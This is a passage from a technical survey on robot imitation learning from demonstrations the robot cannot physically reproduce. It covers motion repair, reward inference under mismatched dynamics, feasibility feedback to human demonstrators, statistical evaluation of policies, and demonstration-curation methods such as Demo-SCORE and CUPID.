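| 40 | 88.2% | 92.6% | 51.0 mm | 44.6 mm |

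Policies trained to follow repaired motions came closer to the raw motions than policies trained to follow the raw motions themselves. Apparently, training on impossible targets reduces accuracy more than the repair does. As the dataset grew, success fell by 5.5 points with repaired motions and by 6.9 with raw ones, although Li and colleagues describe success with repaired motions as stable. The repair improved success at every dataset size but did little to prevent the decline.

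The policies also received repaired motions as targets during the test, so a new motion has to be repaired before the robot can follow it. When a person controls the robot live, the first policy runs in a simulator alongside the robot and repairs the commands as they arrive.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Tracking Easy*, avoid this by training a network to produce repaired motions directly. They group human motions by type, train one tracking policy per group, and record about 30,000 repaired motions, each paired with its human original. The network trains first on a set of ordinary retargeted motions about ten times larger, then on the repaired pairs. The second stage reduced the share of frames with a joint close to its limit from 38.9% to 16.8%, and the share with a self-collision from 1.6% to 0.9%.

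Tracking policies trained on the network's output completed 82 of 92 test sequences, compared with 76 for PHUMA's retargeting and 74 for GMR, a standard method based on inverse kinematics. Most of the difference came from short sequences, and on medium-length ones the network only matched PHUMA. The network is specific to one robot, so a different robot needs its own tracking policies, repaired motions and network.

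A repaired demonstration can be physically feasible and still be wrong. If a clip depends on a missing chair, the repaired version may show the robot falling over, which is feasible. Zhao and colleagues remove such clips before they repair the rest, with checks like those used to filter humanoid data. The repair also minimises distance from the original motion, which does not guarantee that it preserves the motion's purpose. For the three-joint arm, the feasible motion closest to a swing around the books might push straight into them. This rarely matters for dancing or walking, but a repaired manipulation needs a separate test of whether it still accomplishes the task.

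### Inferring what the demonstrator wanted

A route the learner cannot follow can also be evidence about the reward, because the choices along it show what the demonstrator preferred. Suppose a wheeled robot learns from recordings of 100 people walking to a door. Eighty climb a step and 20 take a ramp. At the top of the step, the climbers find wet paint on the direct path, which they can avoid by walking two extra paces. Seventy-two of them take the detour and 8 walk through the paint.

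A logistic choice model assumes that the probability of an option is proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, so people usually choose the cheaper option but sometimes don't. If each step costs 1 and the paint costs $c$, then

$$\frac{P(\text{detour})}{P(\text{paint})} = \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-c}} = e^{\,c-2} = \frac{72}{8} = 9, \qquad c = 2 + \ln 9 \approx 4.2.$$

Walking through the paint is therefore as bad as about 4.2 extra steps. With 80 climbers, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.4.

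The robot cannot climb the step, so a strict feasibility filter would discard all 80 of these routes. The 20 ramp routes never meet the paint, so every value of $c$ fits them equally well, and 20,000 more such routes would not change that. If someone later spills paint on the ramp and a detour adds three steps, a robot using $c = 4.2$ will go around. The filtered data do not determine what a robot trained on them will do. If its training method pulls undetermined costs towards zero, as many do, it will drive through the paint.

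Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Demonstrations made under one set of dynamics leave part of the reward undetermined, including the reward of any state unreachable under those dynamics. If the learner's task depends on that part, more demonstrations of the same kind won't remove the resulting error.

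Using the climbers' routes requires only a small change to the weighted likelihood for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which $Z$ sums over the trajectories the learner could make. The new objective is

$$\sum_i \big[R_\theta(\xi_i) - \log Z_E(\theta)\big],$$

where $Z_E$ sums over the trajectories the demonstrator could make. Once the reward is known, the learner plans its own route under its own dynamics. Its limits matter only in the planning, so the demonstrations need no feasibility weights.

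Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that errors in the inferred reward carry over into planning. They solve reward inference and planning together, which makes the result less sensitive to those errors, and they confirmed the advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

### Modelling the demonstrator

The calculation depends on knowing which options people had. Suppose the ramp is five steps longer than the direct route, and the 20 people who used it were all pushing prams. An algorithm that assumes everyone could have climbed will compare 80 climbers with 20 ramp users and infer that people dislike climbing as much as walking $5 - \ln 4 \approx 3.6$ extra steps. In fact, everyone who could climb did, so they probably dislike it much less than that. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme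 case in which the assumed options make the person's choice look like the worst one available, so the algorithm infers nearly the opposite of the true reward. Using the wheeled robot's dynamics to interpret the climbers would also get their options wrong, because it would leave out the one they chose.

The calculation also depends on how consistently people choose the lower-cost option. If the probability is proportional to $e^{-\beta\,\text{cost}}$, then $c = 2 + (\ln 9)/\beta$, which is 6.4 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 3.1 for $\beta = 2$. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that a wrong $\beta$ does not change which policies the inferred reward favours. This holds if the algorithm infers all the costs, since they then scale together. In the paint example the cost of a step is fixed at 1, so $\beta$ has to be estimated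 from another choice, such as one between two clean paths of different lengths.

Assuming that people act optimally would be worse, because they would then split between the paint and the detour only if the two had equal costs, which would give $c = 2$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise finds that a model of optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification, while models that allow for mistakes tolerate several kinds.

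However, none of these models is robust to errors in the assumed dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error can lead to a very different inferred reward. Suppose an action leads left or right with equal probability, and the rewards are 1,000 and −1,000. The action is then worth 0 on average. If the true chances are 51% and 49%, it is worth 20, and the demonstrator has a strong reason to take it. An algorithm that assumes equal chances will have to infer some other reward to explain this behaviour.

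Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, reach a milder conclusion for rewards that depend only on the state and have a limited size. If $d$ is the largest difference between the assumed dynamics and those that produced the demonstrations, the learner's return suffers by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d.$$

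For each state and action, one adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of transition probabilities, and $d$ is the largest total. Suppose the model misplaces 1% of the probability, so $d = 0.02$, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 1.8, while returns range from −10 to 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 198 and returns range from −100 to 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Viano and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide how accurate a simulator of the demonstrator has to be.

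The two results are compatible. Skalse and Abate's proof covers every possible reward function, including ones with enormous rewards that nearly cancel out, and they note that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the problem. The paint example has only one unknown cost, and if the detour really takes 2.2 steps instead of 2, the estimate rises by only 0.2. When the model of the demonstrator is rough, inferring a few meaningful costs is therefore safer than inferring a flexible neural network reward.

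People's beliefs about the dynamics matter too, since the 8 people who crossed the paint may have thought it was dry. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) infers how people expect the world to respond to their actions by observing them on tasks with known goals, then uses those expectations to interpret their behaviour on tasks with unknown goals.

Using demonstrations from experts with different dynamics complicates direct imitation but can help to infer a reward. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), demonstrations from one expert can be enough if the learner's dynamics differ only slightly from the expert's, while demonstrations from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics can be enough for any learner.

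Villin and colleagues measured the benefit in artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They inferred one reward from 100 demonstrations under a single set of dynamics and another from 100 demonstrations spread evenly over ten very different sets. They then planned with each reward in 1,000 new environments. The largest loss compared with an optimal policy was 0.18 for the first reward and 0.03 for the second. They gave the algorithm the exact dynamics behind each demonstration, but the dynamics of people and unfamiliar robots are rarely known exactly, so the benefit in practice will be smaller.

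### What each approach requires, and when to discard

| Approach | What it keeps | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping states (SILO) | Reachable states and their order | Practice in the environment, a shared state description, and another way past the gap |
| Noising actions (X-Diffusion) | The rough shape of the movement | Some demonstrations by the learner's own body, and actions in a common form |
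| Replacing the grasp | The object's path | A rigid object, accurate tracking, and a simulator of the arm |
| Repairing the motion | The feasible motion closest to the original | An accurate simulator, a well-trained tracking policy, and a check that the motion still serves its purpose |
| Inferring the reward | The demonstrator's preferences | A model of the demonstrator's options, a reward that both agents share, and a way for the learner to plan |

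For a gripper that learns from videos of people, replacing the grasp is a natural first choice if the object is rigid. If the robot has a few demonstrations of its own, adding noise to the actions can work instead. Repair suits whole-body motions because good simulators exist for them. Inferring the reward takes the most modelling, but it is the only approach in the table that would let the wheeled robot learn the penalty associated with the paint.

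Discarding a demonstration is still right when the recording is wrong. If tracking software makes a hand appear to jump half a metre, the jump is not evidence of anyone's preferences, because nobody chose it. Discarding is also right when the learner cannot achieve the goal by any route, such as when the shelf is higher than its arm can reach.

The case for discarding a demonstration is also strong when nobody knows what else the demonstrator could have done, or when the preference depends on the demonstrator's body. If people avoid the paint only to protect their shoes, their detours are a poor guide for a robot with washable wheels. The recordings may not show why people took the detours, so someone has to ask them.

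Discarding infeasible demonstrations loses little when the feasible ones contain the same information. If the people on the ramp had also come across wet paint, the robot could have learned from them how strongly to avoid it, without a model of how people climb steps. Before deleting infeasible demonstrations, it is worth checking whether they include objects, places or choices that the feasible ones lack.

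## Using feasibility while demonstrations are being collected

A score computed after collection can only change how much weight existing demonstrations get. If people see the score while they are still demonstrating, they can repeat a movement in a way the robot can reproduce. The scores can also show which demonstrator to ask for more data.

### Showing people what the robot could follow

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara combine this kind of feedback with weighted behaviour cloning in FABCO, which they present in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface*. People demonstrate with a handheld gripper that has the same two-fingered structure as the robot's hand, while cameras track the gripper's pose (position and orientation). Because the robot takes no part in the demonstration, a person can move faster or reach farther than the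 robot can.

The robot first spends about 2.5 hours following 2,500 random paths. The data serves to train an inverse dynamics model, along with a forward dynamics model that predicts the next pose from the current pose and an action. For each demonstrated step from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$, the inverse model proposes an action $\tilde a_t$, and the forward model $f_{\text{fwd}}$ predicts where that action would take the robot. The score depends on how far the prediction is from the demonstrated pose:

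$$w_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\left|f_{\text{fwd}}(p_t, \tilde a_t) - p_{t+1}\right|}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The experiment used $\sigma = 0.15$, so a gap of 0.01 gives a score of 0.80 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.11. Suppose a hand moves 30 millimetres in a step and the robot can move only 20. If both models are accurate, the inverse model returns the robot's fastest action, the forward model predicts 20 millimetres, and the 10-millimetre difference lowers the score.

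Each prediction starts from the demonstrated pose, so errors cannot compound as they do in a full replay. Nobody has to place the robot in that pose either, which was the obstacle for the one-step f-MDP. But the score depends on two learned models, and the forward model may predict poses the robot would never reach outside the range of the random paths. The models also leave out contact with objects.

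After each demonstration, a screen shows the path coloured by score. Takahashi and colleagues tested this feedback with four people, who inserted a pipette into a vial with a 20-millimetre opening. Each person gave 50 demonstrations with the feedback and 50 without. The table shows how often the resulting policies succeeded in 30 attempts.

| Participant | Feedback and weighting | Feedback only | Weighting only | Neither |
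|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 53% |
| 2 | 97% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| 3 | 93% | 90% | 67% | 27% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 27% | 20% |
| Average | 93% | 85% | 63% | 47% |

On average, feedback alone added 38 percentage points and weighting alone added 16. Once people had feedback, weighting added only 8 more, almost all of it from participant 4, which makes sense because weighting has less to correct when most of the data is already feasible. Participant 2 did well without any help, so the benefit seems to depend on how a person moves to begin with. Four people are too few to say how common each pattern is.

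With feedback, the scores started low and rose as people adjusted, whereas without it they stayed low and varied widely. Participants also rated their workload from 0 to 9.5 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Mental demand was 5.5 with feedback and 4.4 without, and effort was 4.5 with feedback and 3.9 without. The only significant difference was in how successful people felt, which was 2.0 with feedback and 5.5 without (lower is better). Part of this difference may be because only people in the feedback condition were told how they were doing.

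### Adding vibration

The coloured path appears after the movement ends. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, from the same group, adds two motors inside the handle that make it vibrate during infeasible movements. The score now averages six components, three for position and three for orientation, and the screen can show each one separately.

Because the score is an average, a step can pass the training threshold of 0.7 even when one component is completely infeasible. If the other five are perfect, the score is 5/6, or 0.83. By the published formula, the handle vibrates only when the score is 0.3 or lower, so a person feels nothing during steps that score between 0.3 and 0.7, which training will reject.

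Fifteen people took part, five for each type of feedback. In one task they moved a peg past an obstacle into a vial, and in the other they traced a circle, where the main difficulty was the robot's speed limit. Everyone first demonstrated without feedback. The policies succeeded as follows:

| Demonstrations | Peg insertion | Circle tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and vibration | 90% | 88% |
| Vibration only | 66% | 80% |
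| Screen only | 78% | 60% |
| No feedback and no weighting | 0% | 27% |

The comparison with the bottom row overstates the effect of feedback, because those policies also lacked weighting and were trained on people's earliest demonstrations, given after only a minute of practice. The 0% also reflects a strict criterion. A policy failed if it left the permitted workspace, and the demonstrations without feedback often left it.

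Takahashi and colleagues separately tested the effect of weighting on the demonstrations with both types of feedback. Policies trained on all of these demonstrations succeeded in 90% of peg trials with weighting and 88% without, and in 88% of circle trials either way. Policies trained on only the first half succeeded in 76% of peg trials with weighting and 32% without, and in 64% and 36% of circle trials. They conclude that weighting helps most when data is scarce. But the first half also includes the demonstrations people gave while they were still learning, so the data is lower in quality as well as quantity. Training on the second half alone would separate the two explanations.

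In the peg task, demonstrations given with only vibration feedback were the most feasible, but they produced worse policies than demonstrations given with the other two types of feedback. They also varied more between attempts, and the paper suggests that this hurt the policies. With five people per group, the ranking of the feedback types is uncertain, but the result shows that a higher average feasibility score does not guarantee better training data.

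On the circle task, people with vibration alone also reported significantly more effort and frustration, probably because they had to watch their speed continuously. People who had both vibration and the screen still tended to prefer vibration. Neither signal showed people how to correct a movement, so they had to learn by trial and error.

### Checking the robot's limits directly

A designer who has a geometric model of the robot can calculate some of its limits without learning a dynamics model. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeasibleCap*, attach an iPhone to a handheld gripper and run three checks 60 times a second:

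- whether any set of joint angles would put the robot's gripper in the demonstrated pose;
- whether every joint could turn fast enough to get there;
- whether parts of the robot would collide with each other.

The phone shows a virtual arm that is green when the motion passes the checks, yellow when it comes close to a limit, and red when it fails. The phone also vibrates, intermittently for yellow and continuously for red. The yellow warning begins at 80% of a joint's speed limit. For example, a joint limited to 180 degrees per second can turn 3 degrees between checks, so a motion that needs 2.7 degrees turns the arm yellow and one that needs 3.3 degrees turns it red. The checks don't account for forces or for obstacles in the room.

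Yin and colleagues collected ten demonstrations per task with guidance and ten without, then replayed each on a seven-joint arm. Successful replays rose from 8 without guidance to 10 with it for picking up a block and placing it in a bin, and from 2 to 6 for tossing the block in. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in tossing about one time in six.

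The share of infeasible frames shows more clearly how guidance changed people's movements. In pick-and-place, it fell from 83% to 14%. However, 8 of the 10 unguided demonstrations succeeded on replay, although most of their frames had failed a check. One reason may be that the replay software limited the robot's speed and shifted each path to start at the robot's current position, so the robot did not perform quite the motion that the phone had checked. The solver that computes joint angles also sometimes jumped to a very different arm position, which was recorded as a speed violation even though the motion itself did not require moving that fast. A filter based on these checks could therefore have removed most of the usable recordings.

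This is a good argument for storing data as Yin and colleagues do, keeping the original poses and images and saving each frame's label beside them. Anyone can later choose a different threshold, use the labels as weights, or recompute them for another robot. The recordings still reflect the guidance, though, because people changed their movements in response to it.

Four guided tosses failed on replay. The wrist flick that releases the block exceeded the speed limits for only one or two frames, too briefly for anyone to react. Live feedback cannot prevent such violations, so a method that repairs or weights the data afterwards is still useful.

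Demonstrations collected with guidance for one robot often worked on another. When the phone checked the limits of a Panda arm, 7 of 10 demonstrations succeeded on the other arm, compared with 8 of 10 when it checked that arm's own limits. Both arms have seven joints, so this is weak evidence about a robot with three. Yin and colleagues did not train any policies, because the phone could not track its position and record with its wide-angle camera at the same time.

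Earlier systems used headsets. In *ARCap* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the headset shows wearers a virtual robot that follows their hand, and it warns them when they move too fast or when the robot collides with a scan of the room. In a study with 20 people, replay success was over 40% higher with ARCap than with DexCap, which gives no feedback. A policy trained on the first-time users' ARCap data succeeded in 60% of trials, while one trained on their DexCap data failed in every trial.

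*ARMADA* (Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues, 2024) also tested how well people demonstrate after the virtual robot is removed. Across three tasks and 15 people, replay succeeded for 1.3% of demonstrations before feedback, 71.1% during it and 33.3% afterwards. People had evidently learned something about the robot, though not enough to do without the display. The 1.3% baseline is low because people were told to move naturally before feedback, whereas in the other two conditions they were told to control the robot.

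### Spending a budget across demonstrators

Sometimes a team cannot change how the demonstrators move, for instance because they are other robots, but can choose which of them to ask for more data. Cao and colleagues ask each one in proportion to the average f-MDP score of the demonstrations it has already given, which reflects how closely a trained policy of the learner could follow them. If $\bar w_j$ is the average for demonstrator $j$, the probability of asking that demonstrator next is

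$$p_j = \frac{\bar w_j}{\sum_k \bar w_k}.$$

Suppose four demonstrators have averages of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.6, gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.375, 0.0625 and 0.0625. With a budget of 80 demonstrations, the expected numbers from the four demonstrators are 40, 30, 5 and 5. The actual numbers vary because each request is a separate random draw.

Cao and colleagues tried the rule on the three-link swimmer, starting with one demonstration from each demonstrator. The rule led to higher returns than asking all the demonstrators equally often, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also did better with the f-MDP score than with the inverse-model score.

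It would be sensible to collect several demonstrations from each demonstrator before applying the rule, since an unlucky first attempt can make a suitable demonstrator look unsuitable. The rule also always uses the whole demonstration budget, and because f-MDP scores only rank demonstrations within a dataset, it cannot show when every demonstrator is unsuitable. Unless the score includes optimality, the rule would also favour a demonstrator who performs the task poorly but whose movements the learner can reproduce.

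### Slow, uniform and missing demonstrations

Feedback may make people more cautious than the robot requires. Participants in Nechyporenko and colleagues' study reported slowing down and changing the angle from which they approached objects. *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes in five people who used a handheld gripper with and without a virtual robot shown in a headset. The virtual robot reduced the number of demonstrations that broke a joint's position limit from 16 to 3 out of 50, and the number that broke a speed limit from 29 to 11. Average hand speed also fell, apparently because people waited for the virtual robot to catch up.

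Some of this slowing is the purpose of the feedback, but a policy also copies any slowness beyond what the robot needs. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) notes that policies copy the pace of the people they imitate and often run slower than necessary. None of the feedback studies tested whether guided demonstrations led to needlessly slow policies. An easy precaution, used in the pipette experiment, is to tell people to work as quickly as the robot's limits allow. Software can also speed up a slow recording afterwards, but it can't recover a movement that nobody demonstrated, such as a toss that someone replaced with a careful placement.

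It is harder to judge whether more uniform demonstrations are better. In the study by Avdiu and colleagues, the starting poses were much closer together with the virtual robot, largely because people had to line up their gripper with the robot's before each recording. Consistent demonstrations can be easier to imitate, as the peg task suggested, but they give a policy less training data from other starting points.

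*EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to encourage variety instead. A headset shows people how much their current view and hand position differ from earlier recordings, and they can begin a recording in the middle of a task. On a pepper-sorting task, a robot succeeded in 50% of trials with 200 guided demonstrations, the same as with 400 unguided ones, and in 75% with 400 guided ones. Each figure comes from 20 trials. The guidance does not check feasibility, but a system could direct people to poses that are both new and feasible.

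None of the feasibility studies compared policies trained on guided and unguided data in situations outside the demonstrations, such as a new obstacle on the usual route, so their success rates cannot show whether the policies lost flexibility. Until someone tests this, it is reasonable to deliberately vary the starting positions and to record some demonstrations without feedback, storing their labels with them.

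Proportional sampling can also lose a rare strategy. Suppose the fourth demonstrator's average of 0.1 comes from nine infeasible demonstrations and one perfectly feasible one that takes a route nobody else uses. Five more requests to this demonstrator would yield half an example of that route on average, while an equal split of the budget would allow 20 requests and yield two. Cao and colleagues measured only the return on the swimmer, which just has to move forward, so their test was unlikely to reveal such a loss.

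Splitting a quarter of the budget equally among the demonstrators would raise the fourth demonstrator's expected number of demonstrations from 5 to almost 9 and lower the first's by 5. But if the demonstrator is a person, it is more efficient to look at the one high-scoring demonstration and ask for more like it.

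## Checking that the weighting helped

A feasibility score can rank demonstrations correctly without improving the policy much, as happened with WGAIfO. Judging a scoring scheme therefore requires training policies with and without it, using comparisons that make other explanations for an improvement unlikely.

### Which policies to compare

Comparing the weighted policy with one trained on all the demonstrations at equal weight shows whether scoring was worthwhile. But a filter also makes the dataset smaller and less repetitive, which could improve the policy even if the score selects demonstrations poorly. Training on a random subset of the same size separates the effect of the selection from the effect of the smaller dataset. Guan and colleagues used such a subset to show that the success of their selected 3% was not due to its size alone.

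Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, show why a filtered dataset should be compared with both a random subset of the same size and the full dataset. They filtered 300 successful recordings of people of varying skill steering a simulated arm to fit a square nut onto a peg. A policy trained on the shortest half succeeded in 76.5% of trials, against 70.7% for a random half and 79.7% for the full dataset. The shortest recordings were better than average, but discarding the rest brought no gain. None of the filters significantly beat the full dataset in any of the three main settings. All the recordings came from one robot body and the filters did not measure feasibility, but the same comparisons work for a feasibility score.

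A single random subset can do well by chance, so drawing several is better. With a quarter of the data, three random subsets gave success rates between 59.8% and 62.5%. A filter that favoured unusual movements kept 51 lower-skill recordings and only 2 higher-skill ones, and gave 41.7%. It did worse even though its recordings were longer than average, which gave it more transitions than a typical random subset. Feasibility filters can also change the average length, which is a reason to report the number of transitions as well as the number of demonstrations.

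With soft weights, the control is to shuffle the weights among the demonstrations, since there is no subset to match. Shuffling keeps the effective sample size the same, but a demonstration's weight no longer depends on its score.

If some demonstrations came from the learner's own body, comparing against a policy trained on those alone shows how much the demonstrations from other bodies helped. Cao and colleagues had five such demonstrations in the shelf task but report no policy trained on only those five, so how much the other 43 helped is unknown.

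It is also worth training on a set of demonstrations that a person has watched the robot reproduce. The result shows roughly what a perfect yes-or-no score would achieve. It is possible to do better, as Pace and colleagues did by using part of what their own manual filter discarded.

Ranking by length is a useful baseline because it is easy to compute. One published smoothness score is almost exactly the squared length of the recording, and Xu and colleagues found that it ranked the nut demonstrations in nearly the same order as length did. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, found a similar problem in a task where failed recordings ran to 500 steps and successful ones to about 325. Five measures separated the two groups perfectly, but after Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, two of the five did no better than chance. Replay scores can also depend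 on length, because errors compound as a replay goes on.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the weighted policy succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and the unweighted one in 5 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the 13 successes had fallen at random among the 20 trials:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{10}{8}\binom{10}{5} + \binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{4} + \binom{10}{10}\binom{10}{3}}{\binom{20}{13}} = 2 \times \frac{13{,}560}{77{,}520} \approx 0.35.$$

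Chance would produce such a gap about one time in three, so the result is only weak evidence that the weighting helped. With the same success rates, $p$ would be 0.10 for 20 trials each and about 0.003 for 50 trials each.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, it takes about 356 trials per policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same formula gives 39 trials per policy for distinguishing 50% from 80%.

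An alternative is to estimate the probability that the policy with the lower success rate is actually better. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) does this for a policy with 15 successes in 18 trials and another with 11 in 17, and finds a probability of 0.11. For 8 successes in 10 trials against 5 in 10, the same calculation gives 0.09. That result would justify more testing, but it only weakly supports a claim that the method works.

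Running both policies from the same starting positions can reduce the number of trials needed. McNemar's test then uses only the positions where one policy succeeds and the other fails. But if the weighted policy succeeded and the other failed at three of ten positions, and the reverse never happened, $p$ would still be 0.25.

Stopping as soon as the new policy is ahead makes false positives more likely. Sequential tests allow early stopping without this problem. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one for success rates, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to partial credit, such as how far the robot got. The extended test needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance.

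These calculations treat trials as independent, and they compare two particular policies. Judging the scoring method requires repeating the whole procedure with several random seeds, including the scoring if it involves training, and comparing the averages of the runs. Testing five policies ten times each gives more information about the method than testing one policy fifty times.

### Settings, starting states and mixtures

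A sweep over the threshold, or over the scale $\sigma$, shows whether the benefit depends on one lucky setting. The final comparison then needs fresh trials, because selecting the best result from the sweep tends to overstate that setting's success rate. Suppose five thresholds produce equally good policies that succeed 70% of the time, and each gets 20 trials. The best of the five scores will average about 16 successes, even though each policy's expected score is 14.

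Picking the best of several saved versions of a policy has the same effect. Xu and colleagues at first reported the highest success rate that any version reached in 50 trials. By that measure, keeping the shortest 75% of the nut demonstrations raised success from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they tested only the final version of each of the same policies, in 200 trials, the success rate was 79.5% with the filtered data and 80.5% with the full data. They had also changed the random seed for the trials, so they cannot say which change removed the gain.

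Average success can rise even when weighting makes the policy worse from some starting states. Suppose 80% of trials start near the goal, where weighting raises success from 70% to 95%, and the rest start far away, where it lowers success from 70% to 30%. The average still rises from 70% to 82%. Cao and Sadigh warn of this failure when a score uses raw returns. Evaluations should therefore report results separately for each kind of starting state and for each strategy, such as going over the stack or around it. Adding up the weight that each start, strategy and demonstrator receives takes only a few minutes and can be done before any training.

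The test should also vary the share of infeasible data, because researchers often built the published mixtures so that plain imitation would perform poorly. A more informative test keeps the feasible demonstrations fixed and adds infeasible ones in steps. With 100 feasible demonstrations, adding 0, 25, 100 and 1,000 infeasible ones gives infeasible shares of 0%, 20%, 50% and 91%. The run with no infeasible data measures any harm that scoring does, and the others show how large the infeasible share must be before scoring helps. A large gain at 91% is irrelevant to a dataset like that of *HiFi-UMI*, where 98% of the recordings pass a replay.

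The kind of bad data also affects which score looks best. Cao and Sadigh kept the share of perfect swimmer demonstrations at 1% and varied how much of the rest was infeasible demonstrations and how much was poor demonstrations from the learner's own body. As the share of poor demonstrations grew, weighting by optimality alone did better and weighting by feasibility alone did worse.

### Auditing what the filter discarded

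Policy tests do not reveal whether a filter discards feasible demonstrations. To find out, one can draw a random sample of the discarded ones and train a specialist policy on each type of motion, with more practice than the original scoring allowed. If 12 of 50 prove reproducible, the estimated share of wrongly discarded demonstrations is $\hat p = 0.24$. With $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson interval is

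$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.14 \text{ to } 0.37.$$

If the filter removed 400 of 1,000 demonstrations, between 57 and 150 of those were probably feasible. This estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the specialist may also fail at some feasible motions.

Losing the twelve demonstrations matters little if they all repeat a common route. But if ten of them show the only way to reach a high shelf, the threshold is too strict, even if the average success rate is high.

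### Scoring demonstrations by their effect on the policy

Some methods skip feasibility and estimate directly whether a demonstration helps the trained policy. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, introduce Demo-SCORE, which learns from the policy's own successes and failures:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, and save four or five versions of it along the way.
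2. Let each version attempt the task, and label every attempt a success or a failure.
3. For each version except the last, train a small classifier to predict from a single state whether the attempt succeeded. Keep the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of the last version's attempts.
4. Average this classifier's predictions over each demonstration. Discard demonstrations that score below the average for the attempts the classifier trained on, and train a new policy on the rest.

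Chen and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations that all succeeded but used different strategies, some of them hard to imitate reliably. In a simulated task with a square nut, it raised the average success rate across six mixtures of demonstrations from 79.9% to 94.4%. The best rival method, which added the policy's successful attempts to the training data, reached 88.2%. Success fell to 88.5% when the classifiers were not tested on attempts by a different version of the policy.

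On a real two-armed robot, Demo-SCORE raised the success rate by 15 to 40 percentage points in four tasks, with 30 trials per policy. In the strawberry task, it mostly removed demonstrations that approached the fruit from above, a strategy that often failed when the robot copied it.

The main extra work is a second round of training and the attempts, which numbered 100 or 125 per task on the real robot. In the simulated nut task, fewer than 100 attempts still gave 92.0%. The method needs both successes and failures, so it cannot start from a policy that always fails, although giving credit for completed subtasks sometimes solves this problem. Chen and colleagues also warn that the method can reduce the range of states the policy has learned to handle.

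### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how the policy's expected return $J$ would change if one demonstration counted slightly more. Retraining the policy once per demonstration would answer this but cost far too much. They use an influence function instead, which approximates the effect of retraining from the gradients of a policy that is already trained. For a training step $(s,a)$ and an action $a'$ that the policy took in state $s'$, the influence is

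$$\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a' \mid s')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a),$$

where $\ell$ is the imitation loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. A positive value means that giving the training step more weight would make the policy more likely to take $a'$. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right],$$

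where $\tau$ is an attempt of $T$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration scores well if it encourages the actions in successful attempts more than those in failed ones. Suppose the policy succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts, and the inner sums, divided by $T$, average 0.3 in the successes and 0.5 in the failures. The score is $(6 \times 0.3 - 4 \times 0.5)/10 = -0.02$, so the demonstration does slightly more harm than good.

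CUPID removes the demonstrations with the lowest scores, but the user has to decide how many to remove. It also treats the effects of removing each demonstration as additive, but removing two similar demonstrations could lose a skill even if removing only one would do no harm.

Agia and colleagues used 100 attempts per task in simulation and 25 on a real arm. The benefit depended on the task. In a difficult two-armed task, a version of CUPID that also scores demonstration quality beat a standard policy while using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. In the square-nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

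The real tasks included pulling a book from a shelf, where success rose from 11 to 21 of 25 trials ($p \approx 0.007$). In another task, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf, and it had 80 demonstrations of sliding the box and 40 of picking it up first. Agia and colleagues then changed the box's weight distribution, which made sliding unreliable, and the original policy failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and the new policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. Demo-SCORE could not run because the original policy had no successes. Scores that reward smooth or predictable movement did badly because they favoured sliding.

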